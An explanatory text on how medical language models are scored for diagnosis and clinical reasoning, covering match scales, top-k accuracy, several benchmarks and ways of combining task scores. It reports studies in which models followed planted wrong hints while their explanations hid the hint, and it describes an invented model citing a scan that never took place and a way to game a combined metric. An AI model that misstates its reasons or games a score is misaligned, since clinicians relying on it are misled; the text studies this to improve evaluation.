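GPT-4o graded the free-text answers, including its own. Two orthopaedic specialists also graded 120 answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their kappa with each other was 0.95, but this does not measure how well GPT-4o agreed with them.

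### When two diagnoses count as the same

When a model gives its diagnosis as free text, the scorer must decide what counts as a match. "Hodgkin lymphoma" and "Hodgkin's disease" are synonyms, but many answers are only nearly right. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-point scale. An answer scores 5 if it is identical to the reference or correctly more specific, and 4 if the core disease is right but a lesser detail is missing. It scores 3 for the right general category with a major error of cause, site or specificity, 2 for a superficial resemblance and 1 for no meaningful overlap. The paper counts scores of 4 and above as correct because treatment would be largely the same.

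Suppose the biopsy of the invented smoker's larger nodule shows adenocarcinoma, one type of lung cancer, in the right upper lobe:

| Model's answer (invented) | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma of the right upper lobe | 5 | Same disease and site |
| Adenocarcinoma of the lung | 4 | The lobe is missing |
| Lung cancer | 4 or 3 | Too broad, and how much that matters depends on the next decision |
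| Small cell lung cancer | 3 | Wrong type, with a different treatment |
| Lung nodule | 2 | Names the finding, not its cause |
| Heart failure | 1 | Wrong organ |

If a model answers "lung cancer" without naming the type, the scale does not settle whether the answer is correct. The type is irrelevant to the decision to order a PET scan but essential for choosing a drug. A CT scan cannot establish the type with certainty, so a tester who requires it penalizes the model for omitting information it was not given. Testers should decide before the test how specific an answer the available findings allow.

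The reference diagnosis can be too broad. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain, and the most common final diagnosis is "chest pain". If a model names a cause for a patient with that diagnosis, it may be right, but nobody can check it against the record.

Closeness can also come from a classification of diseases instead of a judge. CaseScope gives 1 point for the right disease or a synonym, 0.5 for another disease of the same family and 0 otherwise. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, use ICD-10, the international system of disease codes, which has four levels: chapter, section, category and subcategory. They add to each diagnosis the three levels above it and count the shared codes:

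- Precision is the number of shared codes divided by all the codes in the model's expanded list.
- Recall is the number of shared codes divided by all the codes in the reference's expanded list.

The F1 score combines precision and recall, each averaged over the patients. If the reference is influenza and the model predicts viral pneumonia, the two diagnoses share a section and a chapter, so precision and recall are both 2/4. A prediction of migraine shares nothing with influenza and scores 0.

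This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but distance in the code book does not always match clinical distance. For the smoker's lung cancer, a model that answered "breast cancer" would score 0.25 because all cancers are in one chapter. "Tuberculosis" would score 0, though it is sensible to consider when a scan shows a lung nodule.

Lim and colleagues report that MediPhi, a small medical model, ranked 20th of 22 models on 730 synthetic patients under the usual score and 2nd under theirs. They conclude that the usual scores undervalue specialised models, though MedGemma, another medical model, rose by only one place. The two scores also differ in more than partial credit, because the usual one checks whether the model's list contains one right diagnosis, while the new one compares the whole list with a whole reference list.

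Physicians and models will sometimes be wrong when they judge whether a diagnosis matches the correct one. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), two physicians scored the same 143 lists of diagnoses and gave the same score to 84% of them, with a kappa of 0.66. Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether diagnoses were correct. Its agreement with physicians had a kappa of 0.70 on 56 diagnoses from an AI system and 0.87 on 56 from doctors.

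LLM judges seem to be too strict when they match diagnoses. In four of the five disagreements in Nori and colleagues' check, the physicians thought the judge had rejected a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that their automatic grades were lower on average than blinded grades of the same 297 answers. Wu and colleagues' judge gave scores 0.32 points too low on a five-point scale before they adjusted their rubric to a clinician's ratings, and the gap was 0.03 afterwards. Published accuracies from an unadjusted judge may therefore be slightly too low.

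### Ranked lists and top-k accuracy

Top-k accuracy is the share of patients whose confirmed diagnosis is among the first k entries of the model's list. Top-1 counts only the first entry. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The right diagnosis came first in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere in the list in 78.3%. Brodeur and colleagues rated each list on the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5. A list gets 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis in any position.

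A physician who writes as allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the prompt set no limit on the length of the list. On 101 cases in the version that *Science* published in 2026, top-1 accuracy was 66.3% and top-10 accuracy was 81.2%, a gap that allenlimd attributes to enumeration. The objection is only partly fair, because a doctor who is unsure wants several possibilities, and a list with the right answer in third place is more useful than a single wrong answer. But a list of ten contains at least nine wrong answers, each of which may lead to a test, and top-10 accuracy ignores them.

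A longer list also raises the trivial baseline. In Wu and colleagues' chest-pain records, the most common diagnosis covers 7.4% of patients and the 15 most common cover 33.8%, so a program that listed those 15 for everyone would have a top-15 accuracy of about 34%. In the invented test, if the three most common diagnoses account for 10, 8 and 7 patients, the baseline is 10 patients correct for top-1 and 25 for top-3.

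Testers can limit padding by fixing the length of the list in the prompt. Some also build a limit into the score. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model earns 1 point for a correct entry and 0.5 for a partly correct one. If the reference has five diagnoses, only the model's best five entries count. The model can list up to ten without penalty but loses a point for each entry after that. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) describes a tighter rule that allows at most seven diagnoses, ties each to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, and scores precision as well as recall.

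Two top-5 accuracies may not measure the same thing. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an approximate and an exact version. In the approximate version, a model can succeed by naming an accepted alternative instead of the true diagnosis. In the exact version, it must name the true diagnosis and, during the interactive stages, must also have ordered a test that supports its answer.

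### Expert cases and CaBot

The *New England Journal* cases are a traditional test because each includes an expert's written differential. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built CPC-Bench from 7,102 of these cases, published since 1923. It has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. In the main diagnostic task, a model reads the opening presentation of a case and lists ten diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then checks whether the final diagnosis is on the list and at what rank. Its results matched physicians' judgments on 86% of 1,467 lists.

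The same team built CaBot, a system that searches the medical literature and writes a case discussion in the style of an expert. Five physicians read discussions by CaBot and by the original experts and identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, or 26%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the readers noticed a difference but tended to mistake CaBot for the human expert. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality. Neither result shows that the diagnoses were correct.

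A harder test used referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. CaBot named the right broad category of disease in 50 cases (69%) and the specific disease or gene in 46 (64%), and ranked the right answer first in 35 (49%). The paper's abstract presents the 69% as the share of working diagnoses that CaBot identified, but the 64% matters more to patients, who need a specific diagnosis.

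The reference standard was also weak for most of these patients. Only 26 had a diagnosis from a full evaluation, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13 of them (50%). For the other 46, the reference was the leading hypothesis of specialists who had reviewed the records, and CaBot agreed with it in 33 (72%). The higher rate may reflect that it is easier to agree with another reader of the records than to find the correct diagnosis. In a subset of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot named it in 8 (31%).

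A model's diagnostic accuracy depends as much on how much information it receives as on the difficulty of the case. When Buckley and colleagues revealed the journal cases one event at a time, o3 listed the right diagnosis in 27% of cases after the first event, and its accuracy rose by 28 points by the fifth. A score such as 85 out of 100 therefore needs a note on how much case information the model had received when it answered.

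### The PrIME-LLM study

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on the early and late stages of diagnosis, using the same 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, from the patient's history to examination findings and laboratory results. They answered select-all-that-apply questions in five domains: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. Each model completed every case three times, and medical students scored the 16,254 responses against the Manual's answer key.

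*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's summary of its study, reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed on more than 80% of differential diagnoses. In the paper, Rao and colleagues write more cautiously that this failure rate often exceeded 80%.

They define the failure rate as the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly, so leaving out one right option or adding one wrong option counts as a failure. If a question lists ten possible diagnoses and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), and its failure rate is about 80%. A question about the final diagnosis probably has fewer right answers and so fewer ways to fail, which would explain part of the gap between the two stages.

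The models look better when answers earn partial credit. Overall accuracy, the mean proportion correct, was between 81% and 90% for all 21 models. In the study's regression, differential questions scored 21 points below final diagnosis questions, so if accuracy on final diagnoses was around 95%, accuracy on differentials was around 74%. The differential was still the weakest domain, but a score of 74% doesn't make a model useless.

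The strict score shows whether a doctor could use the list without checking it, because one missing diagnosis can kill the patient. But under this score, omitting a heart attack and adding an unnecessary diagnosis of heartburn count as equal failures. Partial credit is better for comparing models and tracking progress, since the score rises when a list improves from five right entries to eight. However, a list that omits the heart attack can still earn credit for its other entries. Testers should report both scores, and count omitted and superfluous diagnoses separately.

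That separate count would also test the study's main explanation. Rao and colleagues argue that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. A failure rate cannot establish this, because lists that are too long count as failures along with lists that are too short.

The models date from 2024 and 2025. The newest were GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which later releases have superseded. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, so even these models could probably have done better. The study summarizes performance across the five domains as the area of a polygon, which matters more for combining tasks than for scoring diagnoses.

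### What 85 out of 100 leaves untested

A model can name the right disease and still leave out another that the doctor needed to rule out. Suppose that, before the invented test, clinicians write down for each of the 100 patients any dangerous condition that the findings could not yet exclude. They find one for 40 patients, and the testers check whether the model listed it:

| Invented patients | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong | Total |
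|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous alternative listed | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Dangerous alternative not listed | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| No dangerous alternative | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The score of 85 includes 11 patients for whom the model's list of diagnoses was unsafe. One of them has sudden breathlessness and patchy shadows on a plain CT scan. The model correctly names pneumonia, but its list omits pulmonary embolism, which a plain scan cannot rule out. The omission does not harm this patient, but another patient with the same findings may have an embolism.

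The 15 wrong answers are not equally serious either, so Wu and colleagues report a dangerous-miss rate alongside the average score. This is the share of patients with a time-critical diagnosis, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta, for whom the model's answer scored 1 or 2 out of 5. Ten openly available models missed between 24% and 45% of these diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score, 3.33, but missed 30.2%, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 3.25 and missed 24.5%. That gap is only eight of the 139 patients and may be due to chance, but the average scores don't show it.

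High average safety scores hid the same problem in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), where 10% to 18% of each model's outputs scored 2 or lower. The hospital doctors' routine diagnoses did worse, which is a reason to include routine diagnoses as a comparator.

Several scoring schemes now assess dangerous alternative diagnoses separately. Under the rubric in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), a differential is complete only if it includes every must-not-miss diagnosis. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, add a separate flag for safety-critical errors, though they have not yet tested whether raters apply it consistently. Brodeur and colleagues counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses in 18 teaching cases. The model o1-preview listed a median of 92%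 of them, not significantly more than physicians did, although it scored far higher than physicians on how well it set out its reasoning. Eighteen cases are too few to conclude that the model and the physicians were equally good at listing these diagnoses.

The count of dangerous alternatives also needs a trivial baseline. A program that added a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism and a torn aorta to every list would catch most of the 40 without reading a scan. CaseScope reports a low miss rate that is similarly misleading. Qwen2-VL-7B called only 3.3% of malignant or pre-malignant cases harmless, the lowest rate of any open model, because it also labelled 89.9% of harmless cases malignant or borderline. The testers should therefore count warnings that the findings did not justify, and set a limit on them along with the pass mark.

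The invented model listed 26 of the 40 dangerous alternatives, or 65%, with an interval from 50% to 78%. A model can produce a complete list with the right disease at the top without having gathered the evidence for it. On *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but met every requirement, including the necessary questions and tests, in only 29.4%.

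## Scoring the reasoning behind a diagnosis

For the former smoker, the invented model justifies its diagnosis of lung cancer by the smoking, the nodule's irregular edge and its growth since a previous scan that never took place. An answer like this raises three separate questions:

- Are the stated steps medically correct, and true of this patient?
- Did the model gather the evidence it needed, for instance by asking whether an earlier scan exists?
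- Did the stated steps produce the answer, or would the model have said "lung cancer" whatever the nodule's edge looked like?

Reading a model's explanation can show only whether its steps are correct. To judge how well the model gathered evidence, testers need a record of the questions it asked and the tests it ordered. To find out whether the steps produced the answer, they have to change the case and run the model again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, argues that this last question should not be part of a grade for correctness, because a model can give complete and correct reasons that had no part in its answer.

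### Comparing the steps with an expert's

MedThink-Bench contains 500 difficult questions from ten public medical datasets, each with a list of reasoning steps written by medical experts. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, use an LLM judge to score explanations against those lists. For each question, the judge gets the model's whole explanation and one expert step at a time, and decides whether the explanation supports that step:

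reasoning score = expert steps that the explanation supports / all expert steps

Suppose an expert lists four steps for the invented smoker: the size and irregular edge suggest cancer, the smoking raises the risk, the second nodule in the left lung needs its own assessment, and a PET scan should come next. The model's answer supports three of these steps but omits the left nodule, so it scores 0.75. The made-up growth does not lower the score, because the formula has no term for false steps that a model adds. Testers who use this score should count false statements separately.

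To check the judge, medical experts graded the explanations of 12 models by the share of necessary steps they contained. Zhou and colleagues then compared several automatic methods with the experts:

| Grading method | Correlation with the experts' scores | Kendall's tau for the ranking of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Same judge without the expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
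| Text-similarity measures, such as BLEU | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Without the expert steps, the judge scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. An unaided judge seems to score almost any fluent explanation highly. With the steps, GPT-4o mini graded a model's 500 explanations in about 52 minutes for under a dollar, while experts took about 62 hours. The high correlation shows that the judge can apply a checklist, but not that the checklist captures good reasoning, since the experts' own scores also ignored false additions.

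The judge needs to be reasonably capable. Larger judges scored Llama 3.3 70B's explanations between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small Llama models, of 8 billion parameters or fewer, scored them between 0.70 and 0.89. Even GPT-4o mini made mistakes, in one case giving credit for a line of reasoning that the tested model had considered and then rejected.

Reasoning scores and accuracy differed surprisingly widely. Experts gave MedGemma-27B the highest reasoning score, 0.76, but it answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69%, but a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the reasoning score better reflects medical ability, but that seems too generous to a model that gets most questions wrong. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so it may favour long explanations. Testers should report both reasoning scores and accuracy.

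### Tracing each criterion to a source

An expert's list of steps is hard to audit because a reader can't tell which guideline a step came from or whether that guideline is still current. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* with Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language test of 1,536 items. Clinicians broke the expected answers into 6,411 small criteria and linked each one that makes a medical claim to a passage in a particular edition of a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. When a guideline changes, testers can look up which criteria need review, though Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this across successive editions.

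The items come in three kinds. There are 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 852 short scenarios that state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it, and 365 full laboratory reports that leave the model to notice the problem. An LLM judge decides whether each criterion is met, and the Evidence Trace Score is:

Evidence Trace Score = points earned on cases without a critical error / points available on all cases

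Suppose two cases carry 10 points each. One answer earns 8. The other would earn 6, but it treats the result of a test that nobody ran as real, which is a critical error, so it earns 0. The score is 8 / 20 = 0.40 instead of 14 / 20 = 0.70. The smoker's imaginary earlier scan is the same kind of error. If the clinicians had listed it as a critical error, the model would lose every point for that patient, while its MedThink-Bench score would not change.

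Ten models answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 guideline questions correctly. On the short scenarios they scored between 0.29 and 0.66, and on the laboratory reports between 0.18 and 0.45. The criteria for the laboratory reports fall into six stages, which show where the points went:

| Stage | Mean score of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.77 |
| Calculating indices and clinical scores | 0.39 |
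| Matching the findings to published evidence | 0.17 |
| Applying that evidence to the patient | 0.37 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.16 |
| Avoiding the listed critical errors | 0.96 |

The low score for matching evidence is partly due to the instructions. To earn those points, a model had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which suggests that the models could apply guidance they didn't cite. The drop in scores from identifying findings to recommending next steps is harder to attribute to the instructions. No physicians took the test, so nobody knows what score a good doctor would get.

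The judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed well with physicians. On 1,296 decisions about one model's answers to laboratory reports, it had a macro F1 of 0.93 against the majority vote of three physicians. A single physician averaged 0.90 against a reference based on the other two. Agreement was lowest on whether a model had applied the evidence correctly, at 0.85 for the judge and 0.80 for the physicians. Zhao and colleagues did not check the judge on the short scenarios, which account for almost half of the points. Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.06 per 1,000 characters, but adjusting for length did not change the ranking on laboratory reports.

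### Gathering the evidence

Both benchmarks give the model the facts, but a doctor has to obtain most of them by asking questions and ordering tests. *KlinikeBench* tests that part of the work. More than 35 clinicians helped write and evaluate its 333 encounters. In each one, the tested model talks to a patient played by another language model, GPT-5.4-mini. The tested model can also use simulated clinical tools to look up records, order tests or refer the patient. It has 32 turns, including tool calls, before it must record a diagnosis.

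A case passes only if the model meets all four requirements:

1. The diagnosis matches the reference or an accepted alternative.
2. The model has used every required tool. The median case has five.
3. The model has obeyed the case's action constraints, which are rules about the details of an order or other action.
4. The model has asked about every must-ask topic. The median case has four, and a second copy of GPT-5.4-mini judges whether the model raised them.

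The result is a complete-pass rate, the share of cases in which every required element is right at once. These are the results for some of the 31 models:

| Model | Complete pass | Right diagnosis | All required tools used | Mean share of must-ask topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |
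| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.6% | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% |

Like the strict scoring of differential diagnoses, the complete-pass rate can be low because of a few omissions, and it doesn't separate trivial omissions from dangerous ones. If Opus 5 used each of five required tools 85% of the time, independently, it would use all five in 44% of cases. If it asked about each of four topics 90% of the time, it would cover all four in 66%. Multiplying these two rates by the 91% of cases it diagnosed correctly gives about 26%, close to its actual complete-pass rate of 29.4%. So the model probably did most of what the clinicians wanted in most cases.

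The case writer also chooses the required steps, and another clinician might order different tests for the same patient. Without a pass rate for doctors on these cases, we can't tell how far 29.4% is below good practice. The tool check only looks for the required names in the log, so a model fails the case even if it sensibly skips a tool that returns "not available" or a default value. A topic also counts as missed if the patient volunteers the fact before the model asks for it. Part of the low score may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the benchmark's conventions. When the developers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,235 transcripts of successful encounters, its rate of using all required tools on 50 new cases rose from 3% to 33%, while its rate of correct diagnoses rose only from 26% to 39%.

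A model can also pass a case despite doing poor work. After further training, Qwen3-4B passed a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, although some of what it wrote to the patient was garbled.

Each model had one run per case, so chance affects the ranking. The 95% interval for Opus 5's complete-pass rate runs from 25% to 35%, and it leads Opus 5.5 by two cases. Repeated tests on a subset of 50 cases varied much more. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 20% of them in one analysis and 8% in another, apparently with the same patient, judge and turn limit. Grok 4.7 passed 22% of the 50 cases under the standard turn limit, 50% with a limit of 45 steps and 30% with no limit, so some of the jump to 50% was probably luck.

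Because GPT-5.4-mini played the patient, judged history-taking and was also one of the 31 tested models, the developers tried other models in the first two roles. Replacing the judge changed GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on the 50 cases from 30% to as little as 20%, and replacing the patient with GPT-5.4 raised Sonnet 5's from 8% to 24%. The order of the models stayed fairly stable, though the leader sometimes changed. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, and 29.4% is not a reliable estimate of how often a model would properly work up a hospital's own patients.

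The developers also gave some models the patient's full intake record in a single message and asked for a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in conversation than with the record, probably because it could ask for details that the record lacked. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 63.9% with the record but 29.4% in conversation, and DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 64.2% to 18.0%. Both DeepSeek models covered more than 80% of the must-ask topics, so they were asking reasonable questions. They may have failed to combine the answers, or to record a diagnosis properly before the encounter ended. GPT-5.4 scored about 67% with the record, three or four points above the DeepSeek models, so a test with complete case descriptions would have shown almost none of the difference seen in conversation.

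### Whether the stated reasons drive the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. The cleanest test is to plant a known cause and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of the cases. The explanations that left it out gave medical arguments for an answer that came from the hint.

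When no cause has been planted, testers can remove the evidence that a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked the same three models for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but the two rates come from very different groups, the 8 to 14 questions that each model had first got wrong and the 86 to 92 that it had got right. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

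In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing one of them from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Right answers changed less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

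There are at least two more innocent explanations. First, good evidence is often redundant. If the testers delete the smoking from the invented smoker's record, the irregular 9 mm nodule still justifies suspecting cancer, and a model that used both facts should keep its answer. Second, a model that is unsure may change its answer by chance, even when the question stays the same. OpenBioLLM, one of the six, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs on unedited questions. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, about what repetition alone might produce. MedGemma gave the same answer in 96% of repeated runs and changed it after 23% of removals, so its changes probably do reflect the missing evidence. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, two of the concepts they count as decisive, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, do not appear in the published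 outline of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Testers can also change a detail in a question and check whether the model's reasoning reflects it. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapped "mild" for "severe", and altered patients' age or sex. In 72.9% of these edits, the model's reasoning did not mention the new detail and its answer stayed the same. For example, when a question about preventing acute mountain sickness became one about the chronic form, Llama 3.1 8B kept reasoning about the acute form.

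Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5%. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, and the only evidence against the models is that their reasoning did not mention the edit. That omission is sometimes reasonable too, since an explanation of a drug's effect need not comment on the patient's age. The 72.9% figure probably overestimates how often the models ignored something that mattered.

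Xu and colleagues got stronger evidence by editing the reasoning itself. They cut it short, deleted steps or swapped key words, and then let the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. The models could still see the question, so they could have solved it again. But nine of them were also about as accurate when they answered without writing any reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points. The written reasoning seems to have contributed little, at least for multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues call it "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer, not that it misleads. The models whose reasoning they could read were small and are now old, so the finding may not apply to the strongest current ones.

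Edits to a question are more informative when they should change the answer. *MamaBench* (2026) has 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, in which clinicians made the smallest edit that changes the correct diagnosis. It calls a model's failure to follow the change "diagnostic fixation". *MedEinst* (2026) pairs cases that differ in one item of the patient's history, such as a past collapsed lung in one version and a past clot in a leg vein in the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has the tested model propose the smallest plausible change that would make a different option correct, then answer the changed question. In one success, the model doubled one number in a dose calculation, which changed the right answer from 1,500 to 3,000 units of heparin, and it answered 3,000. In one failure, a model changed a demographic detail but gave the same answer as before.

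For the invented smoker, testers could replace the irregular nodule in the written findings with a smooth, fully calcified one, which is almost always harmless. Lung cancer should then drop down the list, and the explanation should say why:

| | Explanation cites the calcification | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer drops down the list | The explanation fits the model's behaviour | Something unstated, or chance, changed the answer |
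| Lung cancer stays first | The model registered the finding but did not act on it | The model ignored the finding |

The testers also need to rerun the unedited case several times to see how often the answer changes by chance. Even the best result in the table does not prove faithfulness, because a model can react to a finding and still misstate its reasons, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out.

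### How far a new fact should shift the judgement

A new fact should often make a diagnosis more or less likely without replacing it. Medical schools test this with script concordance tests, in which the examinee reads a case and a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, for example from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same question, and an answer's score is usually the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

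Suppose the new fact is that a scan from three years ago shows the smoker's 9 mm nodule at the same size, which makes cancer less likely. Of ten experts, six choose −2, three choose −1 and one chooses 0. A model that answers −2 earns 1 point, −1 earns 0.5, 0 earns 0.17 and +1 earns nothing. Partial credit is useful because experts disagree about how much a fact matters. It also creates a trivial baseline, because a model that always answers 0 earns some credit whenever at least one expert chose 0, and full credit when most of the panel considers the fact irrelevant.

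*ER-Reason* (2025) adapts the format to language models, using questions from real emergency notes. Each case comes with three to five possible diagnoses, and new information arrives at triage, after the emergency doctor's evaluation and at admission, as it would in the hospital. Two senior emergency physicians rated each step, and a third settled disagreements. The model therefore has to match a consensus, which is simpler to score but loses the range of opinion a larger panel would provide. Neither version checks the explanation, so a model can shift its rating correctly for a reason it never states.

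### The complete-pass rate in the invented test

The clinicians who listed the dangerous alternatives for the 100 invented patients with a confirmed diagnosis also listed the next tests that they would accept. The testers count how many patients remain as they apply each requirement:

| Requirement (invented) | Patients who meet it and all those above |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right | 85 |
| No dangerous alternative missing from the list | 74 |
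| Right next test chosen | 30 |

The complete-pass rate is 30%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. Most failures come from the choice of the next test, which the model got wrong for 44 patients whose diagnosis and list of alternatives were fine. Before the developer tries to fix this, two clinicians should review those 44 choices without knowing that they came from a model. If the list of accepted tests included only one scan for a patient when either of two would do, some of the failures are errors in the list rather than the model.

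The former smoker is one of the 30. Lung cancer is the right diagnosis, no dangerous alternative is missing and a PET scan is an accepted next step. The model also cites growth since a scan that never took place, but this does not count against it because the three requirements don't cover whether its reasons are true. To fail this case, the testers would have to add a fourth requirement, that the patient's records support every stated reason.

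## Combining task scores into a verdict

The invented model now has four results in different units: an AUROC of 0.96 for screening, an F1 of 0.51 for detection, 0.9 significant errors per report, and 85 correct diagnoses out of 100. Suppose the hospital can choose between this model, A, and a rival, B, which is better on reports but worse on the other three tasks. Which model wins can depend on how the hospital combines the four results.

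### Putting the tasks on one scale

A normalised score places each result on a scale where 0 is the trivial baseline and 1 is perfect:

normalised score = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

For reports, the baseline is the fixed normal text, with 0.8 errors per report, and the best possible score is 0 errors. Model A makes 0.9 errors per report, so it gets (0.9 − 0.8) / (0 − 0.8) = −0.13.

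| Task (invented) | Baseline | Model A | Model B | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Detection, F1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Reporting, errors per report | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis, right out of 100 | 10 | 85 | 55 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | | | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Model A wins on average, although its reports are worse than the fixed normal text. Its developer could raise its mean to 0.57 by giving every patient that text instead.

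The lead is also sensitive to the task weights and to which measure the testers normalise. It disappears if reports count for 29% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three tasks sharing the rest equally. If the testers scored screening by F1, with the always-"yes" program as the baseline, A's screening score would fall from 0.92 to 0.42 and A's mean would drop to 0.41, though B would need rescoring before anyone could compare the two.

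The diagnostic score can change in the same way. A had complete passes on only 30 of its 100 patients. Scoring the fourth task by complete passes, with a baseline of 0, lowers A's mean to 0.40. If 50 of B's 55 correct diagnoses are also complete passes, B's mean stays at 0.50 and B wins.

### The rules and their results

In these formulas, s is a raw score, t is a normalised score and n is the number of tasks.

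| Rule | Formula | Merit | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average of raw scores | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | Anyone can check it | It mixes units, and measures that vary little hardly count |
| Mean normalised score | (t₁ + … + tₙ) / n | 0 and 1 mean the same on every task | A strong task hides a weak one |
| Average rank | Mean of the model's places on the n tasks | It needs no common scale | It ignores the size of a lead and depends on which other models take part |
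| Pairwise win rate | Comparisons won / comparisons made | Same as average rank, and easier to explain | Same as average rank |
| Geometric mean | (t₁ × … × tₙ)^(1/n) | One very weak task pulls the total down | It fails for negative scores and is very sensitive near 0 |
| Minimum | Smallest t | The weakest task decides | It ignores everything else and amplifies noise |
| Polygon area | (t₁t₂ + t₂t₃ + … + tₙt₁) / n | It comes with a picture of the profile | It depends on the order of the tasks |
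| Separate pass marks | Pass if every task reaches its own mark | No task can make up for another | It gives no ranking, and a near miss counts as a failure |

Seven of the rules give these results for the two invented models. The four raw scores have no meaningful average because one is a count of errors.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised score | 0.53 | 0.50 | A |
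| Average rank | 1.25 | 1.75 | A |
| Pairwise win rate | 75% | 25% | A |
| Geometric mean, counting −0.13 as 0 | 0 | 0.50 | B |
| Minimum | −0.13 | 0.50 | B |
| Polygon area, counting −0.13 as 0 | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.25 | Depends on the order |
| Pass marks | Fails reporting | Fails screening | Neither |

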